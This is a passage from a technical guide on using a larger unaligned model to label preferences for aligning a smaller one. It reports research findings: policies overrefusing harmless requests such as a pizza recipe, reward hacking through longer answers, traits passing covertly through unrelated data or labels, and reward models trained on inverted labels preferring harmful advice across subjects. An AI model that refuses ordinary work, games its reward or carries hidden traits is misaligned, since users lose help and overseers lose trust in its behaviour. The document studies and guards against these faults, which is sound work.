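$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Suppose the policy gives three answers to a question equally often: one clear, one adequate and one rude. The first reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, which is the correct order. The second scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, so it wrongly ranks the rude answer above the adequate one.

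The first reward model ranks all three pairs correctly and the second only two, but the second has about 1,900 times the variance. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so the lower bound on that time is about 12 times as long with the first reward model as with the second. The second will quickly move the policy towards the clear answer, and its mistake is in ranking two answers that the policy is becoming less likely to produce anyway.

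In this example, a developer could multiply the first model's scores by 50, but rescaling doesn't help when a reward model uses most of its range on responses that the policy never writes. Such a reward model may clearly separate excellent answers from good ones while giving similar scores to everything a small model produces. Razin and colleagues therefore conclude that the best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice for another. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. In some, a less accurate reward model led to a better policy than the true reward did.

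This could explain the RLCD results. A reward model trained on LLaMA-30B's responses may not have separated LLaMA-7B's responses well. Training lasted at most 80 steps, so a policy that improved slowly would have ended up worse. Yang and colleagues don't report reward variance, and their closest figure is slight evidence against this explanation. On human-labelled helpfulness pairs, the reward model from the 30B simulator gave the preferred response an average probability of 0.628, compared with 0.601 for the one from the 7B simulator. But LLaMA-7B did not write those responses, so the figure doesn't rule the explanation out.

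Accuracy still matters in this theory. A reward model that ranks responses wrongly and gives them widely different scores will quickly train the policy in a bad direction. But some errors matter much more than others, so *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) modifies the usual accuracy measure to give more weight to errors that would mislead training. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the modified measures usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy did. The correlation was still sometimes weak, so no measure can yet reliably replace training the policy and evaluating it.

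In Yang and colleagues' harmlessness experiments, giving LLaMA-30B worked examples to follow when it judged pairs raised the reward model's accuracy from 45.7% to 57.0%. GPT-4 then preferred the policy trained with that reward model to RLCD on harmlessness 57.9% of the time, up from 39.7%. But the policy had become nearly useless as an assistant, answering almost everything with an apology and an offer to ask questions. When told only that someone had just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it apologized and said it wasn't sure how it could help.

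### Larger reward models and judges

Recent work has tested the effect of size at the next step, in the reward model that scores the policy's responses during training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest reward model gave the best results on ArenaHard, a test of difficult user requests, even after an adjustment for style. It also raised accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition by about 3% compared with the smallest.

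The reason seems to be that the larger reward model was harder to exploit. With the 7B reward model, the policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B model. RewardBench scores were a useful guide but did not always predict which reward model would train the better policy.

This is the best evidence that a small policy can benefit from preferences from a much larger model. Unlike in the RLCD experiments, the larger model scored every response during training, with no small reward model in between, and the policy had already been trained to reason. Nobody has run the same test with an unaligned simulator.

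A larger judge doesn't guarantee stable training either. *R-Align* (2026) compared two judges that write out an assessment before giving a verdict, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, by using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. With the 14B judge, the policy kept improving on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tests, but with the 32B judge its average score collapsed. A developer would have had no warning of this, because the judges had similar scores on three standard tests and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The judges also differed in how they had been trained, so their size may not be what caused the difference.

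### When a larger simulator should help

A larger simulator helps most clearly when the smaller one can't do the judging task. LLaMA-7B's judgements produced policies that were hardly better than the untuned model on two of three tasks, while LLaMA-30B's produced clear improvements on all three. Once a judge is reasonably good, making it larger should matter less. In the PaLM 2 experiments, moving from the smallest labeller to the middle one added 11 points of agreement, and moving to the largest added only 4 more.

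Collecting more labels from a small simulator can make up for its random errors but not its consistent ones, so a larger simulator is worth the extra compute if it avoids those consistent errors.

That knowledge then has to pass through the reward model to reach the aligned model. For preferences that depend on facts or careful reasoning, it is worth considering a larger reward model as well, or having the simulator score responses during training.

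The policy must also be able to produce better responses at least sometimes. Reinforcement learning makes good responses more common, but it can only reward responses the policy writes. If a small model's responses all have the same flaws when judged by the simulator, their scores will be too close together for the model to learn much. A developer can check this before training by sampling several responses to each of a few hundred prompts and measuring the spread of the reward model's scores. If the spread is much smaller than it is for the simulator's own responses, the simulator's extra capability may not help this policy.

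For constructed pairs, the existing evidence gives little reason to expect a larger simulator to help without other changes. The developer would probably need to try weaker phrases or let the larger model judge the pairs as well. The evidence is also limited to one family of base models and a fourfold increase in size, whereas a developer today might use a 400-billion-parameter simulator to align a 7-billion-parameter policy.

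The safest approach is to generate a dataset with each simulator, train a policy on each, and compare the two policies directly. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 1.6 percentage points, so a true win rate of 55% would be fairly easy to distinguish from 50%. It would be best to repeat each training run at least once, since a difference between two single runs may be unrelated to the simulator.

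## Faults the smaller model picks up from the simulator

A small model trained on simulated preferences can learn unintended habits. Some of them, such as a stock reply to every question, can be found by reading a few dozen responses. Faults in values are harder to find and usually need a test designed for the purpose. Reinforcement learning can turn a slight regularity in the preference data into something the small model does nearly every time, so the simulator isn't always the main cause.

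### Stock replies and other shortcuts

The worst visible fault in the RLCD experiments was a stock apology that one policy learned from harmlessness judgements LLaMA-30B made with worked examples. Some version of "I'm not sure how I can help with that" is a reasonable response to a user who wants to break into a shed. When another user asked how to make deep-dish pizza from scratch, though, the policy replied that it knew how, but "it would take me lots of time to do".

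Yang and colleagues suspect that the worked examples caused this collapse, because they were all about harmlessness and weakened the parts of the instructions that asked for helpfulness. An empty reply can't do much harm, so it scores well after any prompt. A policy trained with the same simulator but without the examples did not collapse in this way, which supports their explanation. They suggest rewarding helpfulness explicitly, changing the prompts or adding regularisation, but they tested none of these. A policy with this fault gives the same reply to unrelated questions, which is most telling when the questions are harmless.

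Training on constructed pairs caused a similar fault. When the contrasting phrases mentioned only harm, the smaller model gave irrelevant answers. GPT-4 still preferred this model to untuned LLaMA-7B on harmlessness 80.8% of the time, close to the 82.8% for the model trained with the full set of phrases, so a developer who measured only harmlessness would have missed the problem. Developers can address this by naming helpfulness in the phrases and scoring relevance separately on the same prompts.

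Removing references to politeness from the phrases may not have stopped the model from opening with "Thank you" or "Sorry". In one published sample, a user who had called Mormonism a cult asked for the assistant's least favourite religion. The RLCD policy began "Thank you for sharing this with us" and asked what the user hoped to get out of the conversation. Counting how often responses start with the same few words, before and after training, will reveal this habit. The same count on the preference pairs can reveal it earlier, by showing whether an opening is more common among the preferred responses.

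The loss of variety seems to come more from the training than from the simulator. In LLaMA-7B's constructed harmlessness pairs, 95.0% of three-word sequences were distinct, compared with only 66.4% in the responses of the policy trained on them. The policy converged on a few refusals even though the simulator had written many different replies. Checking the dataset's variety is therefore not enough. A stronger KL penalty or a shorter run should help, but would lower the reward somewhat.

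A change in response length can show up in the spread but not in the average. On the harmlessness prompts, the average response stayed at about 67 tokens, but the standard deviation fell from 89 to 29. The policy had learned to give answers of a standard length. A developer can look for paragraphs in reply to yes-or-no questions, use length-corrected evaluation, and balance the data so that the shorter response wins about half the time.

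Longer answers also leave more room for made-up details. When asked about returning a lost wallet, the policy trained on LLaMA-30B's constructed pairs said the wallet was from 2018, a detail that was not in the prompt. Its answer about Thomas Edison went on to invite the reader to take a five-question quiz, as a web page might. The policy trained on LLaMA-7B's pairs gave directions to a New York theatre that placed it at both 47th Street and 50th Street.

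A likely explanation is that a simulator asked for a "helpful" response adds detail, and a small reward model can recognise detail more easily than it can check whether the detail is true. These are single samples, so they don't show how common the fault is. Checking the facts in a few dozen answers would give a rough estimate.

### Values nobody asked for

A base model's preferences reflect the text it learned from, including social and political leanings that aren't in any of the principles. In the work on coherent labels, for example, Llama 3.1 8B's labels for factual accuracy often followed political leaning instead, and base models made slightly more errors than chat models on statements about the rights of different groups.

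The reward model is a second source of unrequested values because it is itself a language model with its own pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined 10 leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of open models. They asked 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They then compared the ranks of words from lists that psychologists had compiled and validated.

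Llama-based reward models gave higher ranks to words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", while Gemma-based ones favoured words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". The difference was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations), and it reversed as expected when the question asked for the worst thing ever. On average, the top 10 answers from the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those from the Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

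Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities of the pretrained models, before any instruction tuning. They also devised a score for comparing two language models directly. If $p$ is the probability that the first model gives a token and $q$ the probability that the second gives it, the score is:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The first factor keeps very rare tokens from dominating. If $p$ is 0.1 and $q$ is 0.5, the score is 0.48. If $p$ is one in a billion and $q$ is one in a million, the ratio is far larger but the score is only about 0.0000035. In the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, both instruction-tuned, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark.

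"Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, and the gap generally grew with model size. So there is no reason to expect a larger simulator to be more neutral. A developer could use the same score to compare two candidate simulators before generating labels.

Christian and colleagues tested whether preference training removes the difference by training reward models from small Llama and Gemma models on identical data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stabilised without closing. Mitigating it seemed to require roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

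In the usual setup the reward model starts from the small model, so this finding applies first to the small model's family. The reward model picks up the simulator's biases separately, from the labels. With 40,000 pairs, as in the RLCD experiments, both sources probably affect it. Generating 100,000 judged pairs would cost only about $200 at the earlier estimate, but this would be only a partial remedy, because more labels should weaken the influence of the reward model's pretraining and strengthen the simulator's.

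A more informative check is to train two reward models from different families on the same labels and read the pairs they disagree on. Those disagreements can't come from the labels, so they point to the reward models' own biases or to chance differences in training. Training the same reward model separately on labels from two different simulators would show what the labels contribute.

The evidence on politics is weaker. Christian and colleagues note that Fulay and colleagues observed political bias in reward models in 2024 but didn't determine its source. The study by Christian and colleagues shows that pretraining can leave lasting preferences in a reward model, but it looked at agency and communion, which are not political positions, and it used one-word answers, which are very different from advice about a real problem. It doesn't measure how strongly a particular simulator would shift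 a small model's politics.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some transfer is harder to detect because the training data contain no visible trace of the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with an animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists sometimes came to favour the same animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a student that, when asked its favourite animal, answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

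The choice of simulator may affect whether faults transfer. The original work found transfer only when the two models shared a starting model, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same pattern with the skill of counting letters. A student that shared its teacher's base model improved after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, reached 9.5% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for its control.

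*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that a bias shifts a network's outputs in small ways that depend on that network's internal structure, so a student with a different structure doesn't learn the bias from them.

However, a shared starting model is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small base models, the students, on number sequences from teachers that favoured an animal. They counted the students that preferred that animal more strongly than any comparable control student did.

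| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance would produce far fewer such students, so the transfer between different models is real but much weaker. Tang and colleagues found more consistent transfer when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token, with success in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. That method gives the student far more information than a preference label does. Even with it, the smallest Pythia model acquired little from larger Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

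Preference labels alone can transmit a trait when the judge and the student are the same model. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B write five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy, told that it loved a particular animal, acted as judge. They measured how much this instruction raised the probability of each sequence, then labelled the sequence with the largest increase better and the one with the smallest worse. They trained the student on these labels with DPO.

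On questions about favourite animals, the trained student gave the judge's animal a higher probability than a control did 80% of the time for cats and 96% for lions. Training on reversed labels lowered these figures to 2% and 4%. The method failed for pandas, where the figure was 44%.

Magistrali and colleagues' scoring rule amplifies the trait by subtracting everything that a neutral judge would prefer. They also tried a more ordinary procedure, in which the same prompted judge compared two sequences in both orders and they averaged its probabilities. This worked much less well, and the labels did not move students in the expected direction for any of the three animals. Using a judge trained to have the bias gave mixed results. Comparing pairs in this way is close to standard labelling practice, so these results are more relevant to most developers. They left judges with a different architecture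 for later work.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested different judges by training students of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with reinforcement learning. The students wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge that favoured one animal scored each string by the probability it assigned to that string. With a judge built from the student's own model, Kim and Choi established that the preference transferred in 17 of 46 experimental conditions. A typical shift changed the relative probability of two animal names by only a few per cent, and the animals that students named rarely changed.

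The experiments established transfer in none of the 46 conditions with a judge from another model family. They also tested 8-billion-parameter judges, including one from each student's own family, in eight conditions where transfer had worked, and again did not establish it. Those judges showed the trait in their scores, but they favoured different strings, which did not push the student towards the same animal. The experiments could still have missed a small effect.

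This is reassuring for a large simulator and a small policy, because two models of different sizes can't have started from the same weights. A larger model from the same family may therefore be nearly as safe in this respect as one from another family. The exception might be a small model made by pruning a larger one, a case that none of these experiments covers.

Choosing a simulator from a different model family does not guarantee that the smaller model will avoid picking up its traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to select existing preference pairs that favoured a hidden trait, and the effect carried over to students from unrelated families trained with DPO. An ordinary simulator would not select pairs for a specific trait. But keeping only the pairs on which a simulator is most confident is also a form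 of selection, and it might strengthen leanings that are weak in the full dataset.

Detecting hidden transfer requires a control. In Kim and Choi's experiments, training moved the students' preferences for reasons unrelated to the judge's preferred animal, and that movement varied more than the trait effect. Comparing a policy before and after training would therefore provide only weak evidence of hidden transfer. The better test is to train a second policy with another simulator and ask both policies about subjects absent from the data.

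Shuffling or paraphrasing a teacher's text destroyed the signal in some earlier experiments. But shuffling is unreliable, because Tang and colleagues kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models using only the frequencies of the teacher's numbers. Rewriting responses also doesn't remove bias in the labels. Kim and Choi removed the transfer in two conditions by rewarding students with the average score of two judges that preferred different animals. Averaging labels from unrelated simulators might work similarly, although Kim and Choi's judges had deliberately opposed traits, which a developer's simulators would not have.

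### When harmful labels in one subject spread to others

Emergent misalignment is a broader failure, in which training a model on harmful examples from one narrow area makes it behave badly in other areas. Researchers first found it in language models trained to write insecure code. Puri and Prakash reported it in reward models in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026).

They trained two strong reward models of about 8 billion parameters, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, on 1,000 pairs of responses about either medicine or finance. In every pair, the harmful advice was labelled as better. The responses in each pair were similar in length and in how cautiously they were worded. They tested the reward models on pairs written by a different model, so that a reward model could not succeed by recognising the style of the training pairs.

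Before this training, the Llama-based reward model never preferred the harmful response in the test pairs. After training on medical pairs, it preferred harmful advice 86.0% of the time across seven other subjects, including law, careers and home safety. After training on financial pairs, it did so 97.3% of the time. The effect was weaker on pairs of answers to eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, where the two versions preferred the harmful answer 16.9% and 36.9% of the time, respectively.

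The damage would have been easy to miss on RewardBench 2, a standard test, where overall scores fell by only about 5 points and both damaged models still scored above the undamaged Qwen-based one. Reward models were also more vulnerable than language models. DPO on the same data raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's preference for harmful responses from 24.8% to about 70%, but none of its 800 answers to open-ended questions was misaligned.

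A control experiment helps separate the effect of harmful labels from that of narrow training. Puri and Prakash trained the same reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one won. It then preferred harmful advice in only 9.5% of the test pairs, but the average gap between its scores for sound and harmful advice shrank from 37 points to 3. Part of this drop occurred because scores in general became more compressed, but the gap divided by its standard deviation also fell, from about 2.8 to 1.3. Harmless but narrow preferences can therefore weaken a reward model's ability to tell good advice from bad.

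Labels from an ordinary base model are a much milder case. Puri and Prakash inverted every label in their harmful datasets, whereas a base model produces a mixture of right and wrong labels. They also started from finished reward models, while Yang and colleagues started from base LLaMA-7B. In the RLCD experiments, the closest thing to an inverted dataset is LLaMA-7B's harmlessness judgements, which produced a reward model that matched people's judgements only 35.6% of the time. Even so, the policy trained with it scored higher on harmlessness than the untuned model under the held-out reward model, so this result shows no sign of a general turn towards harm.

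The study makes errors concentrated in one subject more worrying. If a simulator consistently prefers bad medical advice, the damage may spread to other subjects. Thousands of sound labels on those subjects would presumably limit the spread, but by how much is an open question. A sensible precaution is to check label accuracy by subject, correct or drop the labels for any subject where accuracy falls below half, and test the reward model on pairs of sound and harmful advice from subjects outside the training data.

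### Whether an unaligned simulator avoids other faults

It may still be reasonable to prefer an unaligned simulator despite these faults. Preference training can teach a model to flatter users or refuse harmless requests, and an aligned simulator may pass those habits on to the smaller model.

Yang and colleagues' results with GPT-4 as an evaluator give this argument some support. When they asked GPT-4 which of two responses to a harmful conversation was more helpful, it often declined to choose. When it did choose between responses from the 7B RLCD policy and untuned LLaMA, it agreed with people 63.4% of the time on those conversations, compared with 86.5% on the ordinary helpfulness prompts. They think its harmlessness training probably caused this. An aligned simulator that also declined to choose would leave gaps in the data where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. But this evidence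 comes from one 2023 model, and the harmful conversations may just have been harder to judge.

The case is weaker for excessive refusal in the tuned model. The policy that couldn't explain how to make a pizza learned from a base model's judgements, so no aligned model's habits entered its training labels. The worked examples and the reward were enough to produce the fault. Training with an unaligned simulator can therefore make the smaller model refuse too often, even if the simulator hasn't inherited a habit of refusing.

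The argument remains conjecture when applied to flattery. The experiments with LLaMA did not measure flattery, and a base model may already associate agreement with a good reply because people flatter each other in ordinary text. Some of the principles used for judging also favour friendly answers, which could reward flattery regardless of the simulator. Recent base models may also have learned from assistant dialogues.

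A direct test would be easy to run. A developer could write a few hundred questions in which the user states a mistaken opinion, each with two equally polite answers, one correcting the user and one agreeing. The developer could then compare how often a base model and its aligned version prefer the answer that agrees.

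## Checking and correcting the labels with a few human judgements

Many of these faults are easy to miss in a casual reading of the data. Before using the labels or the tuned model, a developer should compare them with human judgements, in this order:

1. Have people label a random sample of the pairs, and count how often the simulated labels agree with theirs.
2. Show each judged pair to the simulator in the opposite order, and count how often its choice changes.
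3. Work out the agreement separately for each principle.
4. Train a reward model on human preferences, and use it to check the rest of the labels and the policy's responses.
5. Have people compare the final policy with the starting model without telling them which is which.

The first three checks come before any training, so they can save the cost of tuning a policy on bad labels.

### How many pairs people need to label

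If the simulated labels agree with people on a share $p$ of $n$ random pairs, the 95% margin of error is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If human judges agree with 60% of the labels, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points with 200 pairs and 2 points with 2,000. A sample of 200 can reveal very inaccurate labels, but it can't show that weak labels are better than guessing. The harmlessness labels that Yang and colleagues constructed with LLaMA-7B were about 54% accurate. A developer would need about 1,200 human judgements for an 80% chance of showing that such labels are better than chance.

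Comparing two simulators takes more. Suppose that one simulator's labels agree with people 56% of the time and the other's 60%. With a separate sample for each, the number of pairs per simulator that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) is:

$$(1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.56 \times 0.44 + 0.60 \times 0.40}{0.04^2} \approx 2{,}400$$

Two simulators that judge the same pairs can be compared using one set of human labels. Constructed pairs need a separate sample for each simulator, because each writes its own responses. If only the better simulator is right on 12% of shared pairs and only the worse one on 8%, about 1,000 human-labelled pairs are enough to detect this difference in accuracy, instead of 4,800 with separate samples.

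People make mistakes too, which makes good labels look worse than they are. If a simulator is right on 80% of pairs, an annotator is right on 85% and their errors are independent, they agree on only 71%. Taking the majority vote of three such annotators raises the agreement to 76%. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* had three people rank each of about 2,000 sets of responses. Agreement among the raters was 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

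The sample also has to be random. Liu and colleagues describe methods for choosing the pairs that would teach a reward model the most. Other things being equal, a pair's value is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that the first response wins, so a pair at 50% is about five times as valuable as one at 95%. These methods are good for choosing human-labelled pairs for training, but the chosen pairs are harder than average, so measuring accuracy on them would understate the accuracy of the whole dataset.

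### Order and principles

The order check applies only to judged pairs and needs no human labels. The human sample can then show whether dropping the pairs that fail this check would fix the labels.

Measuring the accuracy of each principle separately takes a larger sample. With 16 principles, as in the harmlessness experiments, 2,000 pairs give 125 per principle and a margin of error of nearly 9 points for each. Even if every principle were truly 60% accurate, the chance that at least one would score below 50% by luck would be about one in six. With 25 pairs per principle, it would be over 90%. A developer who finds a low-scoring principle should therefore label a fresh sample for it before changing anything, or group similar principles from the start.

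### A reward model trained on human data

A few thousand human-labelled pairs, perhaps from a public dataset, are enough to train a reward model that can check every simulated label and score the finished policy at little cost. Yang and colleagues used one this way.

Such a reward model makes errors of its own. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, reward models trained on human labels matched new human labels 79.3% of the time on summaries, 76.0% on helpfulness and 72.1% on harmlessness. If a simulator's labels agreed with the harmlessness model's 60% of the time, and the two models' errors were independent, the simulator would be right about 73% of the time. But the errors may not be independent. Yang and colleagues built their checking model on LLaMA-7B, which was also one of the simulators, and shared mistakes would make the labels look more accurate than they are. The random human sample can show whether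 the figure is too high or too low.

The developer should also test the reward model that will train the policy. Yang and colleagues did this with 2,000 human-labelled pairs. One harmlessness reward model was 52.4% accurate, which is only just distinguishable from chance with that many pairs.

Liu and colleagues point out that even a good score is no guarantee, because training moves the policy towards responses the reward model overrates. One precaution is to train several reward models and subtract a penalty from their average score when they disagree. Suppose three of them score one response at 2.0, 1.9 and 0.3, and another at 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The first has the higher average, 1.4 against 1.1. Subtracting the standard deviation leaves the first with about 0.6 and the second with about 1.0, so the policy would learn to prefer the second.

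### Blind comparison of the final policy

For each of their human comparisons, Yang and colleagues showed annotators 200 pairs of responses in random order. The annotators rated each pair from 1 to 8, with no neutral option, and were told to go with their initial reaction. Quick reactions are reasonable for judging tone or obvious harm, but annotators who rely on them will miss a wrong date or dose, so facts need a separate check.

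A sample of 200 comparisons gives about an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 60% from 50%. Having the same chance of detecting a 55% win rate takes about 800. When most responses are acceptable, rating each one separately can be better than comparing them. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* did this for harmlessness, because many responses were equally safe and therefore hard to rank.

### The evaluator needs checking too

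Developers often use a strong model to extend the comparison to thousands of prompts. That gives a precise measure of the model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

In the RLCD study, GPT-4's agreement with people was mostly between 60% and 80%, counting only the comparisons where GPT-4 gave an answer. Agreement was lowest, at 59.0%, when comparing story outlines from the two policies trained with LLaMA-30B's preferences, one on constructed pairs and the other on judged pairs. Both policies were fairly good, so small differences in taste could decide the result.

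On those outlines, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on judged pairs 64.1% of the time, while the human raters gave the RLCD policy the higher average score, 4.76 to 4.24. The human result could be chance, since it is based on only 200 ratings, but GPT-4's preference is too strong over 1,000 comparisons to be chance. The apparent advantage of judged pairs on this task therefore depends on using GPT-4 as the evaluator.

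An evaluator that does well on easy comparisons may still be unreliable on close ones. The developer should have people judge about 200 examples from the comparison of interest, then check how often the evaluator agrees with them and whether it favours one policy more than they do.

### Correcting a win rate for length

Longer responses tend to win comparisons. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, summaries averaged 164 characters from the policy trained on AI labels, 161 from the one trained on human labels and 132 from the starting model. The length-adjusted win rates in that study come from a logistic regression fitted to the human verdicts:

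$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\left(a + b \times \frac{\text{length of A}}{\text{length of B}}\right)$$

Setting the length ratio to 1 gives the adjusted win rate. This adjustment lowered the win rates against the starting model from 71% to 59% for AI labels and from 73% to 61% for human labels. If every comparison had the average length ratio of 1.24, the figures for AI labels would imply a $b$ of about 2.2. A summary 10% longer than the one it was compared with would then win 64% of the time, instead of 59% at equal length.

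Correcting for length can change the conclusion. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after the researchers made this correction.

The method assumes that the regression captures how length affects people's choices, which requires enough pairs of similar length. That would be a problem for the RLCD helpfulness experiment with LLaMA-7B, where one policy's responses were over three times as long as the other's. The method also assumes that extra length has no value of its own. If a longer summary wins because it includes an important fact, the correction removes a real improvement. It is best to report the win rates with and without the correction.

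### Adding human labels to the training data

The simplest way to use human labels is to mix them with the simulated ones. Yang and colleagues tried this with LLaMA-7B as the simulator and humans labelling 20% of the pairs.

| Quality compared | GPT-4's preference for RLCD over judged pairs, no human labels | The same, with 20% human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| Helpfulness in the harmlessness conversations | 71.0% | 59.4% |
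| Helpfulness | 85.4% | 55.8% |

When 20% of the labels came from humans, the choice of simulation method mattered much less, especially for helpfulness. But 20% of a 40,000-pair dataset is 8,000 human labels. Yang and colleagues did not train a policy on the human-labelled pairs alone, so the experiment can't show whether adding the simulated pairs helped.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* tested whether adding AI labels to human ones improved a summarization policy, and found no gain. People preferred the policy trained on both kinds of label to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. However, the human dataset was large, which left little for the AI labels to add. The paper suggests trying far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then collecting human preferences on the resulting policy's responses.

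### Subtracting the simulator's bias

When a few good human labels are simply mixed with thousands of biased AI labels, the biased ones can outweigh them. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the human labels to measure the bias and subtract it, an idea from survey sampling. To illustrate with a win rate, suppose a model evaluator prefers a new policy in 64% of 10,000 comparisons. On 1,000 other comparisons, the evaluator prefers it 65% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time. The evaluator overstates the win rate by 10 points, so the corrected win rate is 54%.

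Their main method, debiased DPO, applies this to training:

1. Label a large set of $N$ pairs with the AI evaluator.
2. Take a smaller set of $n$ pairs with human labels, and have the same evaluator label those too.
3. Calculate the DPO loss $\ell$ on the large set, using the AI labels.
4. Calculate the loss on the small set twice, once with each kind of label. The difference estimates the bias.
5. Subtract that difference from the loss on the large set, and train the policy on the result.

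$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{large set}} \ell(\text{AI label}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{small set}} w\,\big[\ell(\text{AI label}) - \ell(\text{human label})\big]$$

The weight $w$ corrects for human-labelled responses that came from a different model than those in the large set. If the large set's model is 1.5 times as likely as the other model to write the first response and twice as likely to write the second, the pair gets a weight of 3. The developer usually has to estimate these ratios, for example with a classifier that distinguishes the two models' responses. It is simpler to have people label a random sample of pairs from the large set, which makes every weight 1. The developer can reuse the sample from the first check, but then needs new human labels to test the result.

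*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar correction for image generators and shows that it amounts to multiplying the difference between the human and AI labels. If people have labelled one pair in ten, the difference is multiplied by ten. For a pair with an AI label of 0.3 and a human label of 1, the training target becomes 0.3 + 10 × 0.7, or 7.3.

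This also multiplies human mistakes by ten. When the two labels for a pair conflict outright, the correction for that pair keeps lowering the loss as the gap between the two responses' scores widens, so a model that memorises such pairs could train towards extreme scores. Both papers' proofs rule this out by assuming bounded scores. In practice, it would be sensible to keep the training run short and set aside a few human-labelled pairs for checking.

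The method makes other assumptions:

- The human labels are independent and represent the preferences the developer wants.
- Both sets of prompts come from the same distribution.
- The human-labelled set covers the kinds of response found in the large set.
- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The evaluator has not learned from the same human labels. If it has, it will match them too well and the measured bias will be too small.

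### How well the correction works

Xia and colleagues tested the method with evaluators they had deliberately biased towards the first response, longer summaries or text to which the evaluator itself assigned a high probability. By default, 20% of the labels were reliable. The last three columns give win rates against a fixed set of comparison responses for each task.

| Task | AI labels that were right | Simple mixture | Corrected | All labels reliable |
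|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 63.0% | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 63.1% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 67.1% | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed 29% to 55% of the gap between the mixture and fully reliable labels. But the "reliable" labels came from models, so the experiments did not include ordinary human inconsistency. For summaries and dialogue, the same Claude Haiku model supplied those labels and judged the results. When a GPT model judged them instead, the gains were 2.2 points for summaries and 1.6 points for dialogue, and the gain for dialogue is within the margin of error.

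Correction can reduce the number of reliable labels needed. Correction with reliable labels for 10% of the 14,764 summary prompts, about 1,500, did roughly as well as a simple mixture with 30%. With 5%, correction gained 2.4 points according to Haiku but only 0.4 according to GPT.

A second method in the paper corrects the evaluator's preferences on fresh responses throughout training. Its best version raised the win rate on summaries from 65.6% to 75.8% with Haiku as the judge. That version also halves the effective KL penalty, so part of the gain may come from letting the policy move further from the reference model.

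Xia and colleagues did not compare their methods with training on the few reliable labels alone. This comparison matters because correcting a poor evaluator adds noise. In a close contest, one human verdict has a variance of 0.25, while the difference between the human and AI verdicts has a variance roughly equal to their rate of disagreement. Even with unlimited AI verdicts, the corrected win rate is therefore more precise than one based on the human verdicts alone only if the evaluator agrees with people more than 75% of the time. None of the simulated labels in the RLCD study agreed with people that often.

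Training a policy is more complicated than estimating a win rate, but the error bound for debiased DPO also grows as the model's labels disagree more with human labels. Pham and colleagues report more encouraging results for images. Their method beat standard DPO when both used the same number of human labels, and it came close to fully human supervision with a quarter of the human labels.

Chen and colleagues weight pairs by reliability, which needs no human labels. But human labels can reverse a simulator's confident preference for long answers, which weighting can't do.

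### What to do with the results

1. **If agreement is clearly below 50%, overall or for one principle, write new prompts.** Try asking for the most harmful response and reversing the answer, or add worked examples. Test the new prompts on a fresh sample.
2. **If agreement stays near 50%, or swapping the order changes most choices, switch from judged to constructed pairs.**
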